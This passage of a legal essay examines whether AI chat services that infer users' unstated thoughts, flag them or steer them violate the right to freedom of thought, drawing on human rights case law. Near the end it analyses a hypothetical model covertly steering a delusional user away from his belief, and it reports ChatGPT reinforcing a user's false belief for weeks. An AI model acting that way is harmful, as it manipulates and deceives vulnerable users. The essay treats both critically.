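The extended-thought view comes from the philosophy of mind. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that if something outside the head does a job that we would call thinking inside the head, it is part of the thinking. Their examples include working out a sum with pen and paper and rearranging Scrabble tiles to find a word. The psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones (2019), in *The Autonomous Mind*, applied the idea to human rights law. The argument runs roughly as follows:

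1. A process outside the head is thinking if we would call it thinking inside the head.
2. Some writing, searching and chatting fits this description, because the person forms the thought by typing it.
3. The right to freedom of thought exists to protect people's control over their own minds, so it should protect thought wherever it happens.
4. Such writing therefore deserves absolute protection.

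Developmental psychology offers some support for premise 2. O'Callaghan, McCarthy-Jones and colleagues cite the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky's argument that thinking begins as spoken dialogue between a child and an adult and only later becomes silent inner speech. On this account, an adult who thinks aloud with somebody else is returning to the original form of thinking. The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre, who also supports extended thought, stresses the value of trying out thoughts in private. In a passage that ODIHR quotes, she writes that freedom of thought lets people "think ugly thoughts and push them away" before acting on them. The teenager's questions about the manifesto could be part of this process.

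Clark and Chalmers set three conditions for counting a tool as part of its user's mind: the person relies on it constantly and rarely acts without consulting it, its information is easy to reach, and the person automatically accepts what it provides. A notebook might meet these conditions for somebody with dementia. Clark and Chalmers doubted that internet use would, but McCarthy-Jones argues that smartphones and search engines have since changed this.

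The conditions suit stored information, which stands in for memory, better than they suit conversation. A user who believes whatever a chat model writes would meet the third condition, and a user who argues with it would not, although arguing looks more like thinking. The Scrabble tiles are a closer comparison for somebody who types to find out what they think.

In *The state can read your mind*, a later essay that covers chat services, McCarthy-Jones offers a simpler test: the state should not be able to read what people type when it is "genuinely exploratory and unfinished". This would cover a student working out how bad she feels, but not one dictating a job application. However, somebody has to read a message to find out whether it is exploratory, and by then the intrusion has happened. A court could avoid this by presuming that all private chats are exploratory, but that would give absolute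 protection to many chats about shopping and homework. The test also does little to separate harmless writing from dangerous writing, since a plan for an attack may be exploratory and unfinished too.

There is some evidence that surveillance changes what people are willing to explore. McCarthy-Jones cites a study by Marthews and Tucker that compared internet searches before and after Edward Snowden's disclosures revealed mass surveillance in June 2013. Searches for terms that might get somebody into trouble with the government fell by 10%. This is good evidence that people searched differently, but it shows that they thought differently only if searching counts as thinking, which is disputed.

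Shaheed described the extended-thought view without adopting it. He cited studies in which some people, including people with dementia, used phones or social media as a substitute for memory, not necessarily to communicate. He also warned that absolute protection for some forms of expression would cause complications, including in the justice system. He noted that privacy law already gives such material qualified protection, whether or not it counts as thought.

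McCarthy-Jones did not spell out the complications, but an obvious one is that police investigating a murder could never read a suspect's diary or search history, even with a warrant. The essay opens with a similar problem. The British Technology Secretary had to hand over his ChatGPT conversations in 2025, and the public has a legitimate interest in how ministers reach their decisions. In 2019 McCarthy-Jones thought it was not obvious that judges should be unable to authorise searches of minds as they do searches of homes.

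Premise 2 seems plausible for some writing, but premise 3 is the weak step. A diary can be part of someone's thinking and still be evidence that a court has good reason to see, which is rarely true of a thought that has left no trace.

### North American cases on thinking aloud

Courts in Canada and the United States have made remarks that sound like the extended-thought view, and Shaheed quotes two of them. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), a case about a ban on possessing child pornography, the Supreme Court of Canada observed that people talk of "thinking aloud" because "in many cases, our thoughts become choate [fully formed] only through their expression". The Court upheld most of the ban but made an exception for written or drawn works that a person creates alone and keeps solely for personal use. It weighed the value of such private expression against the risk of harm, so it did not treat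 even a diary as absolutely protected. A chat would fit the exception less well than a diary because the company holds a copy.

A year later, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that appeared to show children but were made without real children. It called the right to think "the beginning of freedom" and speech "the beginning of thought". The Court gave these as reasons for protecting speech and did not conclude that speech is thought. It also accepted that governments may prohibit certain categories of speech, such as incitement and defamation.

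Shaheed was wary of using such remarks to bring expression under the absolute right to freedom of thought, because this might stretch that right too far and change the conditional nature of freedom of expression. The American Convention on Human Rights avoids the classification problem by protecting "thought and expression" in a single right, but freedom of thought does not appear to be absolute under that treaty.

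In *Doe v. City of Lafayette*, which McCarthy-Jones describes, American judges disagreed about whether a city had punished a thought or an act. A convicted sex offender watched children in a park, had sexual thoughts about them and left without approaching anybody. An anonymous source reported this to officials, and the city banned him from all its parks. Three federal appeal judges overturned the ban because it punished "pure thought". The full court then upheld it, reasoning that the city had responded to what he did. Officials could know about his thoughts only because he had told somebody, but the first three judges treated the thoughts as separate from the words that revealed them. The compromise view makes a similar separation.

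### Words as expression, unstated beliefs as thought

The compromise, which can be called the unstated-thought view, keeps the orthodox rule about manifestation but applies it to the inference instead of the prompt:

1. A prompt expresses only what the user has chosen to state in it.
2. A belief, feeling or intention that the user has not stated remains unmanifested.
3. A service that infers such a state reveals, or tries to reveal, an unmanifested thought.
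4. The inference therefore engages freedom of thought, even though the prompt is expression.

The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz developed a similar argument about brain scanning. Ligthart and colleagues quote his proposal that the main condition for protection should be "the revelation of unexpressed thoughts", meaning thoughts the person has not manifested through voluntary actions such as speech. He argues that a brain scan bypasses the person and extracts such thoughts.

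Typed text is a harder case because the user supplies the evidence voluntarily. Ligthart and colleagues doubt that even brain scans usually bypass a person's control completely, since the subject normally has to perform a task or look at something. The student has far more control over a message than over her brain activity, but she does not control what the service infers from the message and cannot know which phrases its classifier treats as signs of a plan.

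On this view, protection depends on the exact wording. If the student wrote that she intended to kill herself tonight, she would have expressed the intention herself, and the service would hardly need to infer anything. Since she wrote only that she wants to disappear, a conclusion that she is planning her death goes beyond what she said. Vague messages would therefore receive more protection than explicit ones. This seems reasonable, because someone who states a plan has chosen to reveal it, and the service is freest to act in the clearest emergencies.

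The ICCPR separately supports protecting an unstated thought when that thought is an opinion. Article 19(1) gives everyone an absolute right to hold opinions, and the UN Human Rights Committee reads freedom of opinion as including the freedom not to express one. Ligthart and colleagues conclude that the privacy of opinions is absolute under Article 19. That protection could cover an inference that the teenager sympathises with the attacker's politics, but probably not an inference about the student's despair, because Ligthart and colleagues doubt that information about emotional processing reveals an opinion.

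### The objection from ordinary conversation

People routinely infer one another's unstated thoughts. Children can do it from about the age of four, and a friend who read the student's message would wonder what she meant. Criminal courts do it whenever they decide from a defendant's words and actions whether an act was intentional. If every such inference breached an absolute right, police officers and judges could not do their jobs.

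McCarthy-Jones replies that human mind-reading is limited and that people have evolved defences against it. We are much better at lying than at detecting lies, and adults spot children's lies only slightly more often than chance. Software may overwhelm these defences and give its owner a large advantage over the people it assesses. This is unproven for typed text, and a small classifier may well do worse than an attentive friend.

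A better reply relies on the imbalance of power, which can exist even if the software is no more accurate than a person. The student can see her friend's reaction, correct a misunderstanding or change the subject. A service can assess a billion people without telling any of them what it concluded. McCarthy-Jones cites *Larissis and Others v. Greece*, in which the European Court of Human Rights held that an imbalance of power could make influence on thought improper. That case was about influence, so it supports limits on how a service uses its advantage more directly than it supports limits on inference.

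The objection shows that inferring an unstated thought is not always a violation, since a chat service could not give the student a sensible answer without some such inference. One can still argue that freedom of thought covers the unstated thought, but that only some ways of getting at it are serious enough to infringe the right. Bublitz himself takes this approach and requires "interferences of some intensity or gravity".

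### Whether emotions and symptoms are thoughts

The unstated-thought view protects the student's despair only if despair is a thought, and scientists have not settled whether it is. Shaheed found that neuroscientists agree on little about thoughts except that they arise when billions of nerve cells fire together. Some distinguish thought from emotion by which part of the brain is mainly involved. Others think the brain's functions are too closely connected to separate them this way, and one source he cites compares tracing a thought from beginning to end to "asking where the forest begins".

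Limiting "thought" to deliberate reasoning would not help much. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman counted both fast, automatic processes and slow, deliberate ones as thinking. Other researchers point out that people often cannot stop a conscious thought once it has started. Some experts Shaheed cites conclude that freedom of thought must mean the freedom to develop one's thoughts without improper influence, since it cannot mean full control over them. If they are right, it does not matter that the student did not choose to feel despair.

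Lawyers disagree about how much "thought" should cover. Bublitz defends a "robust" view that includes any mental state with content, as well as the process of thinking. O'Callaghan and colleagues give a similarly wide definition that includes remembering, wishing, sensing and desiring. Ligthart (2025), in *What is thought, or what should it be?*, defends a "moderate" view, on which the right mainly protects thoughts that have a major effect on how a person lives. He relies on the drafters' concern with political, scientific and philosophical views, and on the Strasbourg requirement that a view be cogent and serious.

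This is a serious challenge to the view that the Strasbourg requirement does not apply to thought itself. Bublitz, who holds that view, points out that the Court developed the requirement mostly in cases about outward conduct. The Court has reason to be strict in such cases, because a protected belief can exempt somebody from a general law, such as the duty to do military service. Unmanifested thoughts seldom affect anybody else. Ligthart replies that the Court states the requirement for "the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion" as a whole. Since Article 9 does not protect the manifestation of thought, he argues, "thought" in that phrase can only mean inner thought.

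The Court's wording favours Ligthart, although the reasons for being strict support Bublitz. Ligthart concedes that the Court has not applied the test in a case about inner thought and that there may be good reasons for a broader rule. Bublitz thinks that one of the examples Shaheed collected, the choice of a daughter's name, stretches the concept too far. Absolute protection for the student's despair is therefore arguable under the European Convention and somewhat more likely under the ICCPR, which the Committee reads more broadly.

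Inferring an illness is different from inferring a thought. If a service concludes that a man believes his television is addressing him, it has attributed a thought to him. If it also concludes that he is psychotic, it has classified his condition in a way that may never have crossed his mind. That classification is health information, which is mainly a matter for privacy and data protection law. In practice, though, a service can hardly reach the diagnosis without also inferring the belief.

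Protecting thoughts but not delusions could be hard in practice because, as O'Callaghan and colleagues note, it is not always clear where an eccentric belief ends and a delusion begins. An exception for delusions would also allow a government to remove a dissident's protection by declaring the dissident ill. One could still defend the exception using Immanuel Kant's view that thinking is free only when it follows laws that reason gives itself, which seems to exclude the man's reasoning about his television.

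Existing psychiatric practice poses a problem for the view that delusions are protected thoughts. Stenlund (2021) observes that the laws and ethical principles of psychiatry accept the involuntary use of mind-altering medication. If delusions are thoughts and the right is absolute, such treatment looks unlawful. A court could still count delusions as thoughts and avoid this result by holding that properly regulated treatment is not an impermissible alteration of thought.

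### Criteria for absolute protection

The more mental states count as thought, the more the law needs another way to limit the absolute right. Ligthart warns that an unrestricted right would cause problems for compulsory schooling, coercive treatment in forensic psychiatry and witnesses' duty to testify. The criteria ODIHR lists for separating absolute from qualified protection come from *Freedom of thought*, a 2025 book chapter by Ligthart and van de Pol.

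The approach follows Article 3 of the European Convention, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The prohibition is absolute, but it applies only to treatment that reaches a minimum level of severity, which the Court judges from all the circumstances. Less serious interferences with a person's body or mind fall under the qualified right to private life. Ligthart and van de Pol suggested three factors for freedom of thought: the mental effects of the interference and the method that causes them, the victim's vulnerability, and the context. Ligthart and colleagues later adapted the approach to cases where thoughts are revealed, paying more attention to the type of content and the person's control. A reviewer can draw six questions from their work and ODIHR's summary.

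| Criterion | Question | Favours absolute protection | Favours qualified protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How strongly does the interference affect the person's mind? | Lasting or profound effects | Slight or passing effects |
| Type of content | How strong is the interest in keeping it private? | Political, religious or sexual matters | A preference for tea or an opinion about a television series |
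| Method | How does the other party reveal or change the thought? | Hacking a brain implant, or indoctrination | Asking a question |
| Control | Does the person control what comes out, and their own thinking afterwards? | The method bypasses or undermines control | The person can decline or mislead |
| Vulnerability | Is the person easier to harm or exploit? | Children, people with mental disabilities, detainees | Adults on roughly equal terms |
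| Context | What can happen to the person as a result? | Prosecution or loss of liberty | Refusal of a gun licence |

The criteria leave a large grey area. Ligthart and colleagues include happiness, sadness, memories of a crime and fantasies of becoming famous in it, and think the answer for such content will often depend on context.

They deliberately omit the purpose of the interference, although the Strasbourg court considers purpose under Article 3. If a good enough purpose could keep an interference below the threshold, the absolute right would become a proportionality test. With purpose omitted, a government could not argue that screening for suicide risk falls outside freedom of thought because it saves lives. But a court might let the same argument back in if it accepted "crisis support" as a description of the context. To prevent this, a reviewer should use the context to assess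 the consequences for the user and ignore the operator's reasons.

A threshold also gives governments another way to deny interference, which they already have reason to do. Ligthart and colleagues present their criteria as suggestions for further research and do not explain how to weigh them against one another. The search for a threshold assumes that the right is absolute. Ligthart disputes this in *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought*, arguing that the right is not completely absolute in existing law and should not be. If courts agreed, they could openly allow some limits on the right and would have less need for a strict threshold.

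### Applying the tests to the three users

The teenager has the best claim to absolute protection against an inference. In asking about the manifesto, the teenager stated neither sympathy nor an intention to copy the attack, so either would have to be inferred. Sympathy with the attacker's cause would be a political opinion, which is among the most strongly protected types of content and is separately protected by Article 19(1) of the ICCPR. The teenager's age and the possible consequences, which include a visit from the police, also strengthen the claim. The main counterargument is that the teenager typed the questions voluntarily and could have stopped. On balance, a state that inferred the teenager's politics from the chat would struggle to show that doing so was too trivial to engage the absolute right.

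An inferred intention to attack is also a thought until the teenager states it or acts on it. If the teenager wrote out a plan and asked for help with it, the plan would be expression on both the orthodox and unstated-thought views, and a state could rely on the ordinary grounds for limiting expression.

The unstated-thought view helps the man less, because he has told the service what he believes. The service is left to infer mainly that he is ill, which is health information. The extended-thought view suits his case better, because he is asking the model to help him work out what the messages mean and may be forming his belief in the conversation. His vulnerability and the possible effect on his mind both favour absolute protection, but they are more relevant to what the service does to his belief than to whether it detects one.

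The student's case depends most on details she has not supplied. On the extended-thought view, a passing complaint in the middle of an essay has a weak claim to count as thinking, but a long exchange about whether her life is worth living would have a strong one. On the unstated-thought view, a plan to kill herself would be an unexpressed and deeply private thought. The likely severity depends on what happens next. A helpline banner she can dismiss has little effect, a stored note that changes how ChatGPT answers her next week has more, and a call to the police has more still.

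Her vulnerability is difficult to assess because identifying her as suicidal requires the inference whose lawfulness is in question. A reviewer who counted only the users at risk would also overlook those the system flags by mistake. Reviewers therefore have to apply the criteria to the whole group that a service screens, including a student who only wants a holiday.

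## Testing for forced disclosure, punishment and alteration of thought

Even if the student's despair and the teenager's politics count as thoughts, a chat service does not breach an absolute right merely by affecting them. It has to do something that the right forbids. Three of the four attributes on Shaheed's list are bans on such acts: forced disclosure, punishment and impermissible alteration of thought. (The fourth, an enabling environment, would be a duty on governments to act, and he found it uncertain what this would require.)

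Shaheed called the attributes "proposed" and ODIHR calls them "possible", but some have firmer support than others. The UN Human Rights Committee has stated the rule against forced disclosure, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied it to religious belief. Lawyers widely agree that states may not punish thought, although the leading case is somewhat unclear. Treaty law bans coercing belief, but the tests for manipulation come mainly from scholars. These rules may not bind private companies directly, so the clearest cases are those in which a state school or public agency runs the service.

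### Forced disclosure

The UN Human Rights Committee says that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts. It bases this rule on Article 18(2) of the ICCPR, which forbids coercion in matters of belief, and Article 17, which protects privacy. Article 18(2) has no exceptions, but Article 17 forbids only arbitrary or unlawful interference, so a government could argue that it may compel disclosure for a good enough reason. The Committee put the rule in a paragraph about freedoms that the treaty protects "unconditionally", which counts against that argument.

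The European cases are about religion. Theodoros Alexandridis had to take an oath before he could practise as a lawyer in Athens. In November 2005 the presiding judge invited him to put his hand on the Gospel. He told her that he was not an Orthodox Christian and wanted to make a solemn declaration instead. She agreed, but the official record still stated that he had sworn on the Gospel. In *Affaire Alexandridis c. Grèce* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 9. Under the procedure, every new lawyer was presumed to be Orthodox, so anyone who was not had to say so at a public hearing.

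In the second case, Sinan Işık, a member of Turkey's Alevi religious community, had an identity card that gave his religion as "Islam". He asked a court in İzmir to change the entry to "Alevi". The court refused after the state's Directorate of Religious Affairs advised that the Alevi faith was an interpretation of Islam. Turkey's Constitutional Court had already decided in 1995 that recording citizens' religion for official purposes was not compulsion, though five of its eleven judges disagreed. In 2006 a new law allowed people to leave the religion box blank.

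In *Case of Sinan Işık v. Turkey* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights again found a violation of Article 9, even though holders could leave the religion box on their identity cards blank. The Turkish news report *ECHR Religious Indication on IDs Breaches Convention*, published by Bianet, quotes the judges' explanation that the breach lay in the indication of religion itself, "regardless of whether it was obligatory or optional". In its *Action Report* (2018), the Government of Turkey accepts that the box was the problem whether or not the holder left it blank. An official can also draw a conclusion from a blank box.

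### Whether inference from typed text is compulsion

These cases help the student in one respect. In *Alexandridis* the Court held that a state may not oblige people to behave in a way from which others could deduce their beliefs. A government can therefore break this rule even if it inferred the belief and never made anyone state it.

But the Court was still describing an obligation, and nobody obliged the student to write that she wants to disappear. A service does not compel her to do anything, in the ordinary sense of the word, by drawing a conclusion from her message. This is the main weakness of any claim that mental-state inference is forced disclosure, and it probably defeats the claim of an adult who uses a commercial chat service at home.

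The wording of two European Court of Human Rights judgments supports a wider rule. In *Alexandridis*, the Court wrote that state authorities may not intrude on a person's freedom of conscience by inquiring into their religious beliefs *or* by obliging them to manifest those beliefs, and it used the same construction in *Papageorgiou and Others v. Greece*. If inquiry alone is enough, a government agency that used a chat service to find out which of the service's users were Muslim would interfere with their freedom of conscience, even if they had all typed freely.

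This reading depends heavily on one conjunction. *Sinan Isik v. Turkey*, a summary in the Law and Pluralism case-law database, joins the two parts with "and", which would make compulsion necessary. The state also put some pressure on the applicants in all three cases, so the Court did not have to decide whether inquiry without pressure is a violation. The cases concern religion, so anyone extending them to despair or an unstated plan has to rely on the Committee's broader reference to "thoughts".

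The parallel with *Alexandridis* is closer when the service makes a mistake. Suppose a university's chat service wrongly marks the student as a suicide risk and suspends her access until she explains what she meant. The service has presumed something about her mind, and she can correct it only by revealing what she was thinking. She is in much the same position as the lawyer who had to announce that he was not Orthodox. A high rate of false flags therefore matters to this test too, because each person wrongly flagged may have to disclose something to remove the flag.

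Refusing to answer should not count against her either. Shaheed reports that the right not to reveal one's thoughts arguably includes a right to remain silent without explaining why. A service may ask the student directly whether she is thinking about suicide, and she may ignore the question. If a public body treated her silence as a sign of risk and penalized her for it, she would no longer be free to decline to answer.

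### When people cannot avoid the service

The argument that users type freely is weaker when a school, an employer or a public service requires them to use the chat service. According to Shaheed, the UN Human Rights Committee has treated restrictions on access to education, medical care and employment as forms of coercion. A person who must use the chat service or go without one of these is under real pressure.

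Compulsory use does not always mean compulsory disclosure. A pupil who has to write an essay in the school's chat service can keep to the essay. She would have a stronger complaint if the service refused to open the document until she answered a question about her mood. A service that pupils use for everything, including questions they would once have asked a friend, falls between these two cases. No single message would be compulsory, but a pupil could keep her state of mind private only by watching every word. It would then be reasonable to treat screening her messages for her state of mind as compulsion, although no judgment yet establishes this.

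Letting pupils opt out of a school's mood screening may not work, as *Papageorgiou* shows. The case concerned religious education in Greek schools, and the government objected that the families had not used the procedure for exempting their children. The European Court of Human Rights dismissed the objection because the authorities had no right to ascertain people's beliefs or make people reveal them. An exemption from mood screening would have the same defect if a pupil had to give her reasons. *Sinan Işık* suggests a further difficulty, since a list of the pupils who had opted out could start speculation about what they were hiding. The simplest solution is to leave the screening off unless somebody asks for it, or to provide an equally good service without it.

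It is not settled whether the European Convention absolutely forbids public bodies from compelling disclosure. In *Alexandridis*, the Greek government argued that any obligation to disclose was proportionate and served the public interest. The Court found a violation without weighing that argument, which suggests an absolute rule. Two years later, the Court considered witnesses and complainants who had to reveal that they were not Orthodox to avoid swearing on the Bible. According to Law and Pluralism's *Dimitras e altri c. Grecia*, it found an interference and noted that the law provided for it. Checking whether the law provides for an interference is a step in the test for a qualified right, and the Court would have had no reason to do so if every forced disclosure were automatically unlawful.

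The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, places forced disclosure of religious belief within the inner sphere. Under its guidelines, which the European Court of Human Rights quoted in *Sinan Işık*, the law may not require such disclosure. A cautious reviewer should therefore treat compelled disclosure as unlawful. But the guidelines do not bind the Court, so the reviewer should also expect a government to argue that the disclosure was justified.

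### The proposal to criminalise mind probing

Some scholars would protect unstated thoughts even when nobody has forced their disclosure. In the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's 2025 interview *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, Christoph Bublitz called for "non-negotiable red lines" against altering or revealing thought without consent, even where this makes police work harder. He added that severe interference might require new criminal offences. Together, these suggestions could make "mind probing", or revealing a person's unexpressed thoughts without consent, a crime in serious cases. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* quotes a similarly strict rule proposed by the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe: "No one should be able to probe an individual's mind against their will."

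The argument for an offence draws on how the law treats the body. Touching a patient without consent can lead to a claim for damages and, at least in theory, a prosecution for assault, according to a medical law text quoted in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021). Some legal scholars think the mind deserves equivalent protection. Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel made an influential case for this in 2014, when they proposed a right to mental self-determination. It seems odd that exposing a patient's most private fantasies might be no offence when a doctor who takes the patient's pulse without permission might commit an assault.

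A ban this broad would forbid ordinary care. *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading* points out that psychologists have spent a century developing systematic ways to work out what other people think and feel. Suppose the man with the television is brought to a hospital against his will. A nurse notices him pausing as if to listen and concludes that he is hearing voices. He has not mentioned any voices or agreed to an assessment, but the nurse would be negligent to ignore what she saw. A helpline volunteer who suspects that a caller has already taken an overdose is in the same position.

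Bublitz could point out that he was discussing devices that measure or alter brain activity, and that he had severe interference in mind. In the same interview he also described the rule on such devices as a default prohibition with exceptions in "extraordinary circumstances", and warned against overregulation driven by fear. But a rule with exceptions is hard to reconcile with a non-negotiable red line, and the exceptions do not cover the nurse, because assessing patients is routine.

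A workable offence would have to be narrower. The bodily analogy helps somewhat, since the rule on touching ignores trivial contact. Legislators could also provide a defence for good-faith care. Shaheed cites objections to psychiatric methods that forcibly reveal thoughts "beyond legitimate therapeutic purposes", which draw a similar distinction. A criminal defence need not weaken the absolute human right, because a government can decline to prosecute a nurse without conceding that good intentions justify interfering with thought.

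A narrow offence of mind probing might cover secretly running another person's private chats through a model to expose their sexuality or politics. It probably wouldn't cover a chat service that interprets the student's message in order to reply to it. The offence is still a proposal, so for now anyone challenging such an inference has to use existing rights. *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law* identifies three in the European Convention that apply when a government compels people to provide information: freedom of thought, respect for private life and the right not to incriminate oneself.

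### Punishment for real or inferred thoughts

Shaheed reports wide agreement that states must never punish people for their thoughts, including desires, fantasies and intentions they have not carried out. He adds that a punishment may violate the right to freedom of thought even if the punisher misidentified the thought.

Punishing someone for an inferred thought is objectionable even if they never had the thought, because the objection is to the ground for the punishment. If accuracy mattered, a government that imprisoned the wrong people for their politics could defend itself by showing that they held no such views. This matters a great deal in practice, because when a detector is used to find something as rare as planning an attack, nearly everyone it flags may have no such intention.

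The closest thing to a leading case is the UN Human Rights Committee's *Yong-Joo Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003). In 1984 Kang handed out pamphlets criticising South Korea's military regime and illegally visited North Korea, and in early 1985 he distributed dissident publications on politics, history and economics. The security agency arrested him without a warrant that July and held him for 36 days without outside contact. He said its officers tortured him into confessing that he had joined North Korea's ruling party and taken instructions for espionage. He repeated the torture allegation at his trial in January 1986, but the court relied on the confession and sentenced him to life imprisonment.

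The prison authorities then classified Kang as a communist under their "ideology conversion system", which offered prisoners better treatment and a better chance of parole if they changed their political opinions. Kang denied being a communist, refused to convert and spent 13 years in solitary confinement. In 1992 he and 41 other prisoners challenged the system in South Korea's Constitutional Court, which dismissed the petition because they had filed it too late. The government replaced the system in 1998 with an oath to obey the law. It released Kang under an amnesty in February 1999, although he could still be sent back to prison.

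Before the Committee, the government described Kang as a North Korean agent and argued that freedom of expression could not excuse espionage. The Committee could not examine the alleged torture or the conviction, because both predated 1990, when South Korea accepted the Committee's power to hear individual complaints. It found the conversion system coercive and discriminatory, because the system used privileges and the prospect of parole to change prisoners' political opinions. This violated Articles 18(1) and 19(1), each read with the ban on discrimination in Article 26. The Committee also held that Kang's many years in solitary confinement, apparently based solely on his "presumed political opinion", violated the rules on humane detention in Article 10, and that South Korea owed him compensation.

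Kang's case supports Shaheed's view that a mistaken inference is no defence. The Committee did not need to find out whether Kang was a communist, because the authorities had treated him as one. The case also shows that withholding benefits can be coercive even if the authorities present them as rewards.

The case is a weaker precedent for an absolute right than its facts suggest. The Committee criticised South Korea for failing to show that the system was necessary for a permitted purpose, which is how it would assess a qualified right. It also described the violation as a restriction on expression and on the manifestation of belief. Those terms belong to the outer sphere, although the system was as strong a candidate as any government programme for an attack on thought itself. The phrase about presumed opinion comes from the Committee's finding on detention conditions, which has little direct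 application to someone using a chat service at home.

### Which consequences count as punishment

No court or treaty body has listed which consequences in a chat service would amount to punishment. A reviewer can start by asking whether the inferred thought caused the consequence. For example, two teenagers might send exactly the same questions about the manifesto, and the service might infer that one sympathises with the attacker and the other is doing coursework. Any difference in how it then treats them comes from the inference. If it treats them the same, it has responded to their words, and the case is about expression.

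The Committee has found restrictions on education, medical care, employment and public life to be coercive, which gives a rough idea of what counts as severe. Losing a few paragraphs of an answer is far less severe than any of these.

Refusals will therefore rarely count as punishment. OpenAI's rule limiting detail about past mass attacks applies to everyone, whatever their reason for asking, so it doesn't punish anyone for a thought. A refusal based on inferred sympathy is more troubling, but one unanswered question is a small loss if the teenager can find the same material in a library. If a state school's service made that inference and then refused to help with any history homework, the teenager's education would suffer and the claim would be much stronger.

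Moving a user to a different model is also unlikely to be severe enough to count as punishment. The user may find the new model worse, although the reasoning models that OpenAI uses when a conversation shows signs of acute distress did better in its safety tests. The case would be different if a public body moved everyone it considered unstable to a service that could not help them apply for benefits.

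Closing an account can have serious consequences for somebody who depends on it for work or study, so the reason for the closure is crucial. A company that bans a user for requesting help with an attack plan is responding to what the user wrote, but if it bans a user because a classifier flagged their curiosity as suspicious, it is acting on a thought it attributed to them. American judges disagreed over this distinction in the case of the man banned from his city's parks, which suggests that courts will often be able to describe the same ban either way.

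A lasting flag is the hardest to classify, because a record that nobody uses may do no harm. In Kang's case, however, the prison's classification of him determined how it treated him for years. A stored note about a chat user is far less grave, but as with Kang's classification, each later decision can rest on the earlier conclusion without anybody checking it again. The reviewer should find out what the flag changes, how long it lasts and whether the user can challenge it. If it only makes a helpline number more likely to appear, it isn't punishment. If it closes off services or goes to a school that disciplines the teenager, it is part of a penalty for what somebody thinks the teenager believes.

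### Coercion, modification and manipulation

People change one another's minds all the time, so a rule against altering thought has to allow most influence. Shaheed describes three kinds of alteration that scholars have proposed treating as impermissible.

*Coercion*, the use of force or threats, has the firmest legal basis as a test because Article 18(2) of the ICCPR bans it in matters of religion and belief. The article does not mention thought, but scholars argue that it should cover thought as part of the process that produces belief. The Committee took a similar step for conscience in 1992, when it warned South Korea about coercion in re-educating prisoners. A public school would coerce the teenager if it locked the teenager's account until they disowned the attacker's politics. Arguing against those politics would not be coercion, because the drafters of the ICCPR said that the term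 did not include moral or intellectual persuasion.

*Modification* means changing a person's thoughts without informed consent by acting directly on the brain's chemistry or function, for example through electrical stimulation or forced medication. A chat service that only exchanges text cannot do this, except in the trivial sense that anything a person reads changes their brain.

*Manipulation* works through a person's psychology and takes control of it. It is the form most relevant to chat services and the one the law addresses least. Yildirim-Vranckaert concludes that freedom of thought covers manipulation "on paper" but has provided little protection against it in practice. The legal authority is somewhat stronger for children. In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child urged states to prohibit digital practices that manipulate or interfere with children's freedom of thought,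 and it specifically mentioned automated systems. The EU's AI Act separately bans manipulation, subject to its own conditions.

Cheong's *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values* adopts the legal scholar Helen Norton's definition of manipulation, which distinguishes it from persuasion, coercion and deception. Persuasion appeals to a person openly, and coercion applies pressure that the person knows about. Deception requires a false statement about something verifiable. Manipulation exploits emotional or other weaknesses through hidden influence and may involve no false statement. Norton adds that the influence works to the speaker's advantage. If this is essential, a company that secretly steered a user solely for the user's good would not be manipulating them.

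There is evidence that people can be influenced without noticing. Cheong describes an experiment in which an AI writing assistant trained to favour certain opinions affected what people wrote and what they thought afterwards. Shaheed cites five experiments in the United States and India in which biased search rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Both findings concern opinions that people may have held loosely, so they are poor guides to how easily a chat model could change a fixed delusion.

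### Covertly steering a user away from a belief

Suppose the man asks what the messages from his television mean, and the operator has instructed the model never to contradict him. The model responds as if the messages were real. Over several days it hints that they are becoming less frequent, praises him whenever he talks about something else, and leaves out anything that might support his theory. His interest in the television fades, and he never learns that the model was trying to make it fade.

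Shaheed suggests four factors for deciding whether an influence is manipulative. The table applies them to the man's case and to an undisclosed change of model after the student's remark about disappearing.

| Factor | Question | Covert steering | Undisclosed model switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Did the user freely agree, knowing what would happen? | No, and the man may lack the capacity to agree | Perhaps in general terms, but not to this switch |
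| Concealment | Would a reasonable person notice the influence? | No, because the method depends on secrecy | Only if she notices a change of tone or asks |
| Unequal power | Can the user change or challenge what happens? | No, because he does not know about it | She can ask which model is replying, but the router chooses |
| Harm | Does it cause harm or undermine rational decisions? | It bypasses his reasoning, even if he feels better | Probably slight, unless the new model also steers her |

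The first three factors all count against covert steering. Harm is harder to judge, because the man may well be better off. Commentators disagree about whether harm is essential to manipulation or only an aggravating factor. Shaheed notes that undermining rational decision-making may impair freedom of thought even when the result is generally desirable. Bublitz, however, considers the aim relevant, along with the person's awareness and control and whether the influence exploits a weakness.

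The man should be protected from deception even if his reasoning about his television has already failed and leaves the model nothing to undermine. Otherwise, anybody could deceive people with mental illness about whatever they were mistaken about, when their vulnerability is a reason for more protection. A model can also disagree openly, as ChatGPT does in OpenAI's sample reply about passing aircraft. The user could argue with that reply or ignore it. This is persuasion, and freedom of thought does not protect anyone from hearing that they are wrong.

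Leaving a false belief alone may not be neutral either. ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks's false belief for nearly a month, and at least two of Shaheed's factors, harm and unequal power, seem to be present in his case, whether or not anyone intended the result. A reviewer should therefore apply the test to replies that strengthen a delusion as well as to those designed to weaken one.

Shaheed says that assessments "could consider" these factors, but courts don't have to apply them as a legal test. He says the list is incomplete and the importance of each factor varies with the relationship. He suggests giving more weight to unequal power when software filters what children see, but requiring harm before condemning a parent's influence on a child. A reviewer can use the factors to make a strong argument that a public body violated the man's freedom of thought by covertly steering him, but cannot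 treat the point as settled.

### The dispute over undisclosed routing

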